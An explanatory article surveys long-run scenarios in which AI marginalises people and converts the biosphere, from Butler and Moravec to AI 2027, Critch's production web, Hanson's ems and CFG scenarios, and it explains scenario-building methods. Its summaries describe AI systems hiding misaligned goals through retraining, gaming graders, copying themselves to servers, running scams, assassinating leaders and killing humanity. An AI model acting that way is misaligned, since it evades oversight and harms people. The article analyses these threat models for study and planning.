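# Long-run scenarios in which AI transforms the biosphere and people become marginal

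## What would it mean for people to become a minor presence on Earth?

Long-run scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) describe how it might change the Earth over decades or centuries. In some, machine industry comes to use most of the planet's energy, materials and land, and people end up few, powerless or extinct. Writers have imagined such futures since at least 1863. Researchers now disagree about what steps would lead to them, and about whether forests, oceans and other species would meet the same fate as people.

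A world in which people are a minor presence could look prosperous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which output grows fast and technology keeps improving. Wages have shrunk to almost nothing as a share of income, but people live on dividends, state transfers or a universal basic income, and may live well. Almost all economic activity, however, serves the machines, which build vast computing facilities and run calculations that no person understands, towards goals that have nothing to do with people. Today's economy is far from this. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product, and pay for labour is about 60%.

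### Biosphere, technosphere and the place of people

The biosphere is all living things on Earth together with the air, water and soil they depend on. The technosphere is all human-made and machine-made structures, together with the energy and material flows that keep them running. In *Scale and diversity of the physical technosphere*, Zalasiewicz, Williams and colleagues give a preliminary estimate that the technosphere weighs about 30 trillion tonnes. That is about 100,000 times the mass of all human bodies, or some 4,000 tonnes for every person alive. The estimate includes farmland and waste as well as buildings and machines, but excludes mines and tunnels. People are already a minor presence by weight, so becoming a minor presence must mean something else.

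*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) describes people as organisms in the biosphere and builders of the technosphere. Zalasiewicz and colleagues likewise treat the technosphere as something people produce and now depend on. In the long-run scenarios, the technosphere could continue without people if machines design, build and repair other machines. A definition of the technosphere that covers this case has to include what machines make.

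Human marginalisation means that people still exist but have little share in the world's resources, decisions or space. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) uses a broader concept, human disempowerment, for the loss of people's present autonomy and dominance in relation to other beings and the environment. Including dominance is open to question, because a human government that chose to give half its land back to wild animals would give up some dominance but keep all its influence.

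Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of marginalisation. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. Suppose that human incomes at first equal total output, and that output then grows a hundredfold while incomes double. People are twice as rich, but their incomes are only 2% of output. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or affect what happens to them. This could happen if machines outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Total output could rise in either case, so growth figures alone would not show which was under way.

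*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*, so a population that can no longer reproduce is not extinct while any of its members live. The paper distinguishes extinction from two other permanent outcomes, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. People could survive permanent disempowerment and even prosper materially. An argument for extinction has to explain why scattered populations, living in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt, and evidence of severe disruption does not explain that. An argument for permanent disempowerment does not require a disaster, but it has to show that people have lost every realistic way of taking decisions back, since a society that delegates a great deal to machines may still be able to overrule or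 replace them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that human life needs substantial resources, so a humanity that no longer commands any could plausibly die out. That worry is reasonable, but extinction is a further step in the argument, and people could lose their influence without dying out.

### Two separate questions

The fate of people does not determine the fate of other life. Human rule can harm the biosphere, as it already does. The technosphere recycles only a small part of its materials, whereas living systems recycle theirs almost perfectly. Zalasiewicz and colleagues regard the resulting waste as a considerable threat to the biosphere and to the technosphere's own further development.

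A large technosphere also need not ruin the planet. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) presents ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now, as a guide for astronomers who look for signs of technology on other planets. Three of the ten have extensive technospheres, yet from space Earth's spectrum would look the same as it did before agriculture. The test is coarse because it concerns gases that a distant telescope could detect, such as nitrogen dioxide from industry, and a clean spectrum would not prove that forests or fisheries were intact.

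Whether people keep their influence and whether the biosphere survives are two questions whose answers give four combinations. In the first, people keep their influence and the biosphere survives. For example, in *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes a world around 2050 in which robots run all industry, human voters tax the robot companies and build laws into their software, and people live in ecological preserves if they choose. The second combination, human rule over a converted biosphere, needs only that today's technosphere keep expanding under human direction. James Lovelock's book *Novacene* (2019) is an example of the third, in which machines outgrow human control but preserve organic life because it helps to keep the planet cool.

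The fourth cell comes from Moravec's 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's record of past predictions. In his scenario, a company fails and leaves its robots unsupervised in space. The robots turn into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and plunder all local materials to make more machines, and the pampered retired humans on Earth face a serious problem.

| | Biosphere kept | Biosphere converted |
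|---|---|---|
| **People keep influence** | Moravec's retirement: voters govern and tax robot industry | Today's technosphere, still expanding under human direction |
| **People lose influence** | Lovelock's *Novacene*: machines preserve organic life for its cooling effect | Moravec's robots gone wild, which turn local materials into machines |

Both questions are matters of degree, and the grid's cells mark only the extremes. Extinction is the most extreme case in the lower row, whether or not other life survives. The grid also doesn't show how well people live. People without any influence might still be comfortable, and the earliest text in this tradition predicted that they would be.

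### The idea since 1863

Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while living in New Zealand. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that he first wrote a dialogue about the theory for *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, and followed it in June 1863 with a letter under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied natural selection to machinery. Butler argued that people's choices about which machines to improve do for machines what natural selection does for animals, only faster, and that people give machines more power to regulate themselves every year. He concluded that "in the course of ages" people would find themselves the inferior race.

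Butler expected people to live in mild captivity, kept by machines as people keep horses and dogs, and probably better off than in their wild state. He reasoned that machines need people to feed them, mend them and above all reproduce them, so the interests of the two races are inseparable. This argument holds only while machines depend on people, and Butler allowed that they might one day develop reproductive organs of their own, though he thought the day very remote. If machines no longer needed people, his letter would give little reason to expect kindness beyond the serene temper he imagined in them. Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and says that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

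In the books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998) and in his 1993 essay, Moravec described how this change might work economically and when it might happen. In the essay, three things support human control: robots cannot vote, the law is part of each robot company's character, and companies need human customers to earn the money they pay in taxes. But Moravec also describes how each might weaken. Companies would come to understand their customers so well that they could steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". Divisions in space that outlived their parent firms would rarely face situations their built-in laws covered, and would redesign themselves without direction from voters. From then on, selection would determine which of them survived.

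In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his later synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec says more bluntly that robots could quite quickly "displace us from existence". He thought "tame" machines might support people for a while, but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones. He was not much alarmed, because he thought of the machines as humanity's children. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article on the book, compares the people of his future to animals in a nature preserve, or pets. Across his writings, society moves through three of the grid's four cells, from retirement under human law to life in a preserve to a world stripped for parts. A society's place in the grid at one date is therefore a poor guide to its place a century later.

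The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the selection argument a more general form in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). If minds can be copied and compete for resources, those that put everything into work and copying will outnumber those that spend some of their resources on play, art or company. The world could eventually be full of efficient activity but contain very little that anyone would value, perhaps not even consciousness. This could happen without anyone intending it and without hostile machines. Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level that is strong enough to limit the competition. He wrote mainly about the minds that would survive, and much less about land or ecosystems.

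In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible results of the attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some people, who lament their fate. In "Conquerors", AI gets rid of humanity as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, while in "Descendants" it replaces humanity but allows it a graceful exit. In "Reversion", people avoid superintelligence by going back to a society without modern technology. The outcomes differ mainly in who is in charge. Conn's summaries barely mention other living things, so several of the twelve could sit in either column of the grid. In "Enslaved God", for example, people confine a superintelligence and use the wealth it produces for good or ill, and the fate of the biosphere depends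 on what its owners want.

### From distant ages to decades

Moravec based his dates on computer hardware. He compared the human retina with computer-vision programs that do similar work, and estimated that matching it would take a billion calculations a second. He scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain. Computing power had grown a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, so he expected sufficient hardware in less than fifty years, and robots with general human competence between 2030 and 2040. That level of ability is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. According to The Futurist, other experts at the time thought computers would need centuries to reach human intelligence, if they ever did.

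Graphics cards for home computers passed ten trillion calculations a second in the late 2010s, although equal arithmetic does not guarantee equal ability. Abilities have also arrived in a different order from the one Moravec expected. His general-purpose household robots did not appear between 2000 and 2010, but by October 2026 AI systems could write software, use other programs as tools and work through tasks of many steps. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing that month, list planning, tool use and a part in developing new technology among the features that distinguish AI from conventional machines. They also examine how progress could feed on itself when AI assists AI research, which is one reason to think in terms of decades. Another reason is that some newer scenarios depend on less advanced AI. Gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through step-by-step replacement, requires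 machines that compete successfully with people in most roles, but it can happen without a sudden leap to superintelligence. Neither reason gives a date. Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume that AGI will arrive, and they point out that many of the proposed scenarios rely on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date and a probability, so people can later score its accuracy. A scenario is a consistent account of how the future could unfold from stated assumptions. It need not include a probability, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues give none for any of their ten. Moravec attached dates to his future, while Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that he really does not like it when people ask what will happen.

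## Which scenarios have been written, and where do they differ?

Since 2016, several researchers have described such futures event by event, in one case with a date for almost every step. In most of their scenarios, machines can run the economy without people. The researchers disagree about whether a machine has to seize power first, whether anyone has to want people dead, and how much of the Earth's surface the machines would use.

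### A machine takes power, then wants the land

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) dates its events more precisely than the other scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it on 3 April 2025. It has two endings, which diverge near the end of 2027. In the "slowdown" ending, people remain in control. The authors wrote the "race" ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. That ending runs to 2035.

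The story starts with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at every task. The writers call this roughly their median guess, and think it could happen up to about five times faster or slower. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

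The turning point comes when OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using its best model, Agent-4, despite signs that it does not have the goals staff tried to give it. Quick retraining removes the warning signs but leaves the problem, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to gather power on Agent-4's behalf. Agent-5 wins over officials with good advice and conventional lobbying, which it does much better than any human. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control of their future.

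In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own government that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries open special economic zones where AI plans production. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations but actually serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it. Most people pretend to do their old jobs or relax on a very generous basic income.

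By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months it expands around human settlements, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, when people have become too much of an obstacle, Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones hunt down the survivors. By 2035 datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth, and machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the sun. Only stored genomes and brain scans remain of the old biosphere. Bioengineered creatures that resemble people sit in offices and approve of the machines' results.

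In *AI 2027*, people lose control because Agent-4's goals differ from its makers' goals, and they are killed about two and a half years later because they occupy land that could be used for a growing industry. An AI with equally alien goals that needed less land would have had less reason to kill them.

Critics have focused on the killing. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives extraordinary new technology to only one side, and argues that if people had it too, the biological attack would be far from certain to succeed. He also wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that people in the race ending never work out how to make such AI. Their disagreement therefore rests largely on whether anyone can build advanced AI that reliably serves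 its users, because AI defenders without that loyalty may side with the attacker.

### Industry kills people and nobody means it to

People could also die without any such attack. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI researcher Andrew Critch and mathematician Jacob Tsimerman classify possible omnicides, meaning the killing of all or almost all people, by who, if anyone, intends them. The five classes are, in order, omnicides that nobody intends and those intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, and by AI itself. A catastrophe that fits several classes goes into the earliest one. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates because they consider killing more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

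Their unintended case begins in 2026, when companies in many sectors let language models handle their correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, eventually making up perhaps 2% of the figures on big-city streets. People befriend them. By 2028 or 2029 the public is debating whether robots are sentient, and many robots join in on their own behalf because people have trained or asked them to. A growing number of jurisdictions give certain robots the same legal rights as humans. AI advisers draft policy for politicians who rubber-stamp it, and some countries later let AI systems stand for office.

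In one scenario, unionised robots enter the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They soon outperform people in almost every remaining job and become the world's main producers and consumers. People become a minority of customers and voters. In region after region, farmland earns more from solar panels and machine infrastructure than from crops, so food supplies shrink. In some places, pollution rises to levels toxic to people but harmless to machines. Farming is eventually abandoned worldwide, and within a few years most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

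Robots in the story do deliberately kill violent protesters "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman would count an omnicide as intended if an attempt to kill some people led to the death of almost everyone. Here the protesters' deaths do not cause the famine, so the omnicide still counts as unintended, but only narrowly. The outcome also depends heavily on the robots' legal status. If they had remained property, their earnings would have gone to human owners and they would have had no votes. A few owners might still have let everyone else starve, but governments could have taxed those owners on behalf of a human electorate.

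The taxonomy also has a story for each of the other classes. Automated armies escalate a border conflict into a global war, a robotics company under attack releases a pathogen, and terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds. In the story about AI's own intentions, two AGI systems win a war with the help of human allies and give the survivors pleasant lives. The systems quietly build an economy that does not need people, then harvest the whole organic biosphere, including people, as fuel and building material for new carbon-based machines. This is the only one of the five stories in which machines consume living things in general. In the unintended case, Critch and Tsimerman describe the loss of farmland but do not mention forests or oceans.

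Critch published an earlier story without a villain on 31 March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story, which he calls the production web, has no dates. It begins with software that helps managers run companies and turns out to be able to replace them. Companies that hold back from automation fall behind. Heavily automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities trade increasingly with one another, and with robotic manufacturers they form a self-sufficient network. Within a few years machines replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

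For a time people do well, because the companies sell them excellent goods at very low prices. This makes it hard to bring a case against the companies, since competition law depends on whether consumers are worse off. The companies also stop using banks and human currencies, so auditors can no longer follow what they do. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies serve people or only appease them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the companies are too well defended and too essential to people's basic needs for anyone to stop them. They gradually use up or destroy things people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

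Critch then retells the story with the details changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries either give way or lose importance. The ending is the same each time. He calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning it tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going if one member wanders off, whoever is in front. In the production web, competition to produce keeps the process on course, so correcting or closing a single company would not change the outcome.

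Critch suggests making sure that every company and AI system has strong preferences against human marginalisation and extinction, and lowering the pressure to compete. The first remedy is needed because his ending requires machines with the wrong objectives as well as competition, even though no single machine is to blame. Shareholders have to breathe, so a company that faithfully served them would spend money on keeping the air breathable. Critch's companies don't, because their real objectives are large, opaque sets of parameters left over from the early boom in management software. *Gradual Disempowerment* extends this kind of argument to culture and the state.

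### People retire while faster minds work

In both of Critch's stories, people's wealth or income fails to protect them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes a world in which it does, at least at first. An "em" is an emulated mind. Engineers scan a particular person's brain and run a computer model with the same connections, which behaves much as that person would. Hanson assumes that cheap ems will arrive within about a century, and that other kinds of AI will by then be less than halfway to human ability. That order of arrival looks less likely than it did in 2016, because today's AI systems were not built from brain scans.

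An employer can train one em and copy it a million times. Copying drives wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities, and ems take over most jobs. The economy doubles every few weeks. The era lasts only a year or two by the calendar, but a typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person and would experience it as a thousand years or more. Hanson does not describe what comes after the era.

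In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that all humans must quickly retire and live on investments in the em economy, though collectively they are rich and get richer fast. A person who owned nothing would not be supported by that collective wealth automatically, so how people fare depends on how widely shares are held or how willing people are to give to one another. The ems crowd into a few very dense cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume, and leave the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while".

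That period could be short, because an economy that doubled every month would be almost 17 million times larger after two years. Much of the growth might be in computation and more efficient hardware, which take up little room, but even a small increase in land use for each unit of output would add up quickly at that rate.

Hanson compares humans in this world with the foragers and subsistence farmers whom industrial society marginalised. A critic at Econlib (2016) calls this a bizarre use of "marginalised", arguing that nobody would apply the word to foragers who owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, because they would be fabulously rich and ultimately in charge. The point about wealth is fair, and Hanson's retirees also have almost the whole planet to live on, but their control over decisions is less secure. If an owner checked the accounts once a day, a typical em would go unsupervised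 for nearly three years of its own time between checks.

It is also uncertain whether the two groups would remain at peace. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, describes possible conflict between em cities, between fast and slow ems, and above all over the copies that employers create for one task and then delete. Hanson does not expect those copies to resist, but he accepts that instability in em civilisation would limit how long humans live. His book describes working ems in detail but only sketches the retired humans, who take up about 2% of it according to another post at Econlib (2016).

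### Futures in which AI stalls or governments slow it

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios meant to help policymakers test their plans. Each starts in mid-2025 and has two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI automates AI research and speeds it up, and in whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems.

In "Plateau", developers run out of high-quality training data. AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them and never master long tasks, and investors lose patience. In 2027 the leading company trains a model with five times more computing power than any public model has used, but it improves only modestly, and AI shares crash. By 2029 people use small, cheap AI systems every day and see them as one more tool. No machine economy develops, and energy use is a temporary worry. In the scenario,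 progress stalls by late 2026. That did not happen, but a later stall could have much the same effect.

In CFG's other ending for "Plateau", the outcome changes because one training run succeeds. Competitors copy the method. Hackers strip the safeguards from a freely available model, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows. Governments ban the open release of large models, and by 2029 the world has settled into constant vigilance.

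In "Diplomacy", a small accident changes the course of events. An AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before the authorities shut it down. Nobody dies, but the public is frightened, and governments take safety research seriously for the first time. In the better of the scenario's two endings, dozens of countries agree in 2031 to license and tax advanced AI. *AI 2027*'s race ending has no such public warning. Its AI avoids any visible misbehaviour until it can no longer lose, and people trust it more as the weeks pass without incident.

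The CFG scenario closest to the race ending is the "Loss of control" ending of "Take-off". AI systems run most organisations by 2030. In early 2032, small drones assassinate dozens of leaders within 24 hours, and their replacements all promote building robots quickly. The AIs behind the attacks have conflicting goals, so they design a joint successor, Descendent, to pursue a weighted compromise. Because some of these AIs still care about people, Descendent spares a network of safe zones with a combined area the size of North America, or about a sixth of the world's land.

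People there are healthy and comfortable, and free as long as they do not try to leave. Births fall so far that by 2196 only 220 million people remain, less than 3% of today's population. Critch and Tsimerman set aside this route to decline. Descendent meanwhile spreads to hundreds of star systems. CFG describes the Earth as "watched over, preserved", but does not explain what Descendent built on the other five-sixths of the land or whether wild species live there.

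No other CFG ending goes this far, though in the alternative ending to "Take-off" people grow rich and increasingly feel that they are no longer in control. CFG chose the scenarios to be varied and thought-provoking as well as plausible, and gave the endings no probabilities, so one ending in ten does not imply a 10% chance.

### What the endings depend on

Similarities between these stories are weaker evidence than they look, because the writers read and help one another and may not have come up with the same plots independently. In both *AI 2027* and "Loss of control", rival AIs settle their differences by building a common successor, but CFG thanks Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for advice or comments. Critch and Tsimerman cite both *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

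In most of the darker scenarios, people prosper before they are harmed, so prosperity doesn't show that they are safe. They have luxurious incomes shortly before the attack in *AI 2027*, cheap goods for much of the production web, and growing abundance before the assassinations in "Take-off". In the terms of *Gradual Disempowerment*, relative disempowerment comes first, and absolute disempowerment follows once machines no longer need human cooperation. In Critch and Tsimerman's unintended famine, by contrast, people can see food running short while it happens.

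The scenarios include much less detail about other species than about people. Kokotajlo and colleagues are the most explicit, describing a converted planet and a store of genomes. In the other scenarios, readers have to infer the fate of the biosphere from remarks about farmland, oxygen or where people live.

The last column of the table names one assumption for each ending. Without that assumption, the first three endings would probably be better for people. Hanson's ending and the one in "Loss of control" would be worse, because people's survival there depends on the machines respecting property or feeling sympathy for people.

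| Scenario | Sudden or gradual | Intended or not | What happens to the biosphere | Assumption that changes the ending if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Gradual loss of control, then sudden killing in 2030 | Intended by an AI | Machines convert the Earth's surface and keep only genomes and scans | OpenBrain keeps using an AI whose goals it has failed to correct |
| Critch and Tsimerman, unintended case | Gradual, over several years | Not intended | Solar panels and machinery replace farmland, and pollution rises in some regions; wild areas not described | Robots gain legal rights, and with them incomes and votes |
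| Critch, production web | Gradual, with no dates | Not intended | Industry depletes farmland, fresh water and oxygen | Nobody restrains competition between automated companies |
| Hanson, *The Age of Em* | Fast by the calendar, but peaceful | Nobody intends harm | Ems stay in a few dense cities, at least for a while | Ems respect human property |
| CFG, "Loss of control" | Sudden takeover, then slow population decline | Takeover intended, decline not | Descendent reshapes the world outside the safe zones; wild species not described | Some of the AIs care about people |
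| CFG, "Plateau", first ending | Gradual adoption, no takeover | Does not apply | No conversion by machine industry | Larger training runs stop producing large gains |

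## How is a long-range scenario built?

Some writers of long-range scenarios start from the present and imagine what happens next. Others list the things they are unsure about and work out which outcomes could occur together. The method affects which futures appear and how easily a reader can see how a scenario reached its ending.

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) follows a common practice of dividing scenarios into three types. Predictive scenarios concern what will happen, explorative ones what can happen, and normative ones how to reach a chosen target. Most stories about machines and the future of the Earth are explorative. *AI 2027* is partly predictive because it gives dates for its events.

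### Two uncertainties and four futures

The best-known method grew out of planning at the oil company Shell. Wack (1985) draws on his years there in *Scenarios* to argue that forecasts worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s. From the early 1970s, forecasting errors became more frequent and were occasionally enormous. Shell's planners wanted managers to prepare for several futures rather than bet on one.

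The usual method starts with a list of everything that could affect the answer to the planners' question. Planners separate the trends they are confident about from the uncertainties, as Paul Schoemaker recommends in *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995). The trends go into every scenario. For example, the number of young adults in twenty years depends largely on how many children have already been born. Planners then choose the two uncertainties that matter most and cross them to make a four-cell grid. They write a story about how the present could lead to each cell, and check how their plans would fare in all four.

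*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise. The two uncertainties are whether oil-producing countries act together and whether their region stays at peace. War and a united cartel lead to an embargo, while peace and a divided cartel let growth continue. When a real embargo came in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought through a supply disruption. That success made the method famous, but *Polyscene* describes the evidence that scenario planning reduces tunnel vision as mixed.

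A writer can ask whether people keep their influence and whether the biosphere survives, then combine the answers into a grid of four outcomes. The Centre for Future Generations also organised its scenarios around two questions. Such a grid is easy to remember, but it leaves every other factor to the writer, so two people could fill the same cell with quite different arrangements for energy, ownership or war.

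Over fifty years, an axis may disappear. A planner in 1972 could sensibly have chosen US-Soviet relations as an axis for scenarios of 2022, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and all four scenarios would have had to be rewritten.

### Every combination except the contradictory ones

Morphological analysis allows more than two factors. Analysts list the factors, give each a few possible states, and write out every combination. They then compare the states two at a time and remove every combination that contains two incompatible states. For example, "people are extinct" is incompatible with "people own most machines".

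The pairwise comparison saves a lot of work. Five factors with four states each give 1,024 combinations but only 160 pairs of states to check, and ruling out one pair removes 64 combinations. Hundreds of futures may still remain, so analysts have to choose a handful by some other rule.

The method cannot show that one state makes another more likely. For example, narrow ownership of machines and a well-fed public can coexist, so the method keeps the pair even if an analyst thinks the first would usually undermine the second. It also lists end states without showing how the world reached them.

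Judgements about what can coexist also become outdated. An analyst who followed Moravec in 1990 might have ruled out software-writing machines arriving before household robots, which is what happened. The table also cannot include a factor that nobody has thought of yet.

### Adding up influences

Cross-impact balance analysis, or CIB, uses opinions about which factors promote or hinder others. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001 from a family of methods that began with work by Gordon and Hayward in 1968. It suits subjects where experts have views about causes but no reliable equations. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes an application in which each factor is an entire global system.

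Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, gives the rule in full. The procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the factors and give each one two or more possible states.
2. Score how strongly each state of one factor directly promotes or hinders each state of every other factor. The usual scale runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no influence.
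3. Pick one state for each factor. This combination is a candidate scenario.
4. For each factor, add up the scores that the chosen states of the other factors give to each of its possible states.
5. Keep the scenario only if every chosen state has the highest total among its alternatives. A tie for the highest total is allowed.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every combination.

Let Cᵢⱼ(k, l) be the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j, and let zᵢ be the state chosen for factor i. A scenario is consistent if Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) for every factor j and every state l of that factor.

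Weimer-Jehle illustrates the rule with five acquaintances who can each approve of a statement, reject it or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. In both, two of the acquaintances, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion, although neither influences the other directly. The sums can therefore reveal indirect effects that nobody entered in the table.

A smaller example, with all the arithmetic shown, has three factors: whether ownership of machine capital is wide or narrow, whether industry grows on Earth or off it, and whether people keep or lose political control. The scores are invented, based on the assumptions that wide ownership helps people keep control, that people in control spread ownership and push industry off Earth, and that industry in space is harder to tax and police. In each cell, the first number applies to the first state in the column heading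 and the second number to the other state.

| Influence of | On ownership: wide / narrow | On industry: on Earth / off Earth | On control: kept / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ownership | – | −1 / +1 | +2 / −2 |
| Narrow ownership | – | +1 / −1 | −2 / +2 |
| Industry on Earth | +1 / −1 | – | +1 / −1 |
| Industry off Earth | −1 / +1 | – | −1 / +1 |
| Control kept | +2 / −2 | −2 / +2 | – |
| Control lost | −2 / +2 | +2 / −2 | – |

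One possible scenario combines wide ownership, industry off Earth and continued political control. Wide ownership scores −1 from off-Earth industry and +2 from continued political control, a total of +1. Narrow ownership scores +1 and −2, a total of −1. Industry off Earth totals +3 against −3 for its alternative, and continued control totals +1 against −1. The scenario is consistent because each chosen state has a higher total than its alternative.

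In this example, a rejected state's total is always the chosen state's total with the sign reversed, so a scenario survives if none of its three chosen states has a negative total.

| Ownership | Industry | Control | Totals for the three chosen states | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | On Earth | Kept | +3, −3, +3 | No |
| Wide | On Earth | Lost | −1, +1, −3 | No |
| Wide | Off Earth | Kept | +1, +3, +1 | **Yes** |
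| Wide | Off Earth | Lost | −3, −1, −1 | No |
| Narrow | On Earth | Kept | −3, −1, −1 | No |
| Narrow | On Earth | Lost | +1, +3, +1 | **Yes** |
| Narrow | Off Earth | Kept | −1, +1, −3 | No |
| Narrow | Off Earth | Lost | +3, −3, +3 | No |

Two futures remain, and they are exact opposites because of the way the scores were invented. Reversing every state leaves all the totals unchanged, so any consistent scenario must have a consistent opposite. The result therefore doesn't show that humanity faces a stark choice.

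A different opinion about one effect can also rule out a future. Suppose an analyst shares Moravec's worry about unsupervised robot firms in space, and scores the effect of off-Earth industry as −3 for kept control and +3 for lost control. In the happier future, kept control then totals −1 and the scenario fails, leaving only the future with narrow ownership, industry on Earth and lost control. With scores of −2 and +2, the totals would tie at zero and both futures would remain.

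*Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) treats the results as fixed points of one panel's judgement rather than measured equilibria. The list of consistent scenarios can change if the scoring scale gives strong influences more weight relative to weak ones, but not if every score is multiplied by the same number.

Analysts can also start from an inconsistent scenario and repair it by switching failing factors to their highest-scoring states, recalculating, and repeating. Suppose the example starts with narrow ownership, industry off Earth and control kept. If the analyst switches every failing factor at once, the scenario ends up alternating forever between two inconsistent futures. Switching only the factor that fails by most leads in two steps to narrow ownership, industry on Earth and lost control. The repair rule never affects which scenarios are consistent, but it does affect the route taken,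 which is therefore poor evidence about the order of events in history. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026), which adds random shocks to this kind of analysis, calls the result "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and recommends it for exploration and stress-testing.

The method is harder to apply over fifty years because the table of influences assumes a fixed list of factors. Fifteen factors with three states each need 1,890 scores, and a sixteenth would add 270. Existing scores may also go out of date. For example, ownership might strongly affect political control while owners make decisions, but only weakly once their software decides for them.

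### Turning stories into numbers

Climate and energy researchers often combine narratives with computer models, an approach called story-and-simulation. *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios* (Kosow, 2015) describes the steps. A group writes several storylines that cover a range of futures. Modellers translate the main forces in each storyline into numerical inputs and run the model. The group then revises the storylines based on the results, and the modellers run the model again.

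How a modeller translates a storyline into numbers matters a great deal over long periods. If a storyline says that machine industry's energy use grows "rapidly", one modeller might enter 5% a year and another 10%. After fifty years, energy use would be about 11 times its starting level at the first rate and about 117 times at the second. Both modellers have followed the storyline, but the consequences for land and climate would be very different.

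Supporters hope that the model will expose contradictions in the story. Kosow points out that it can check only the parts it covers, so a model of land and energy would not reveal an implausible claim about voters. Readers may also struggle to trace the result, since storyline writers often leave their assumptions unstated and models can contain hundreds of undocumented ones. She cites Schweizer and Kriegler's reconstruction of well-known emissions storylines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and the published set lacked several fully consistent futures.

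Futures in which people become marginal are especially hard to project because modellers usually fit economic equations to a past in which people did the work, earned the wages and bought the goods. If machines take over those roles, the fitted relationships may stop holding in the period the scenario describes.

### Backwards from an ending, or forwards by date

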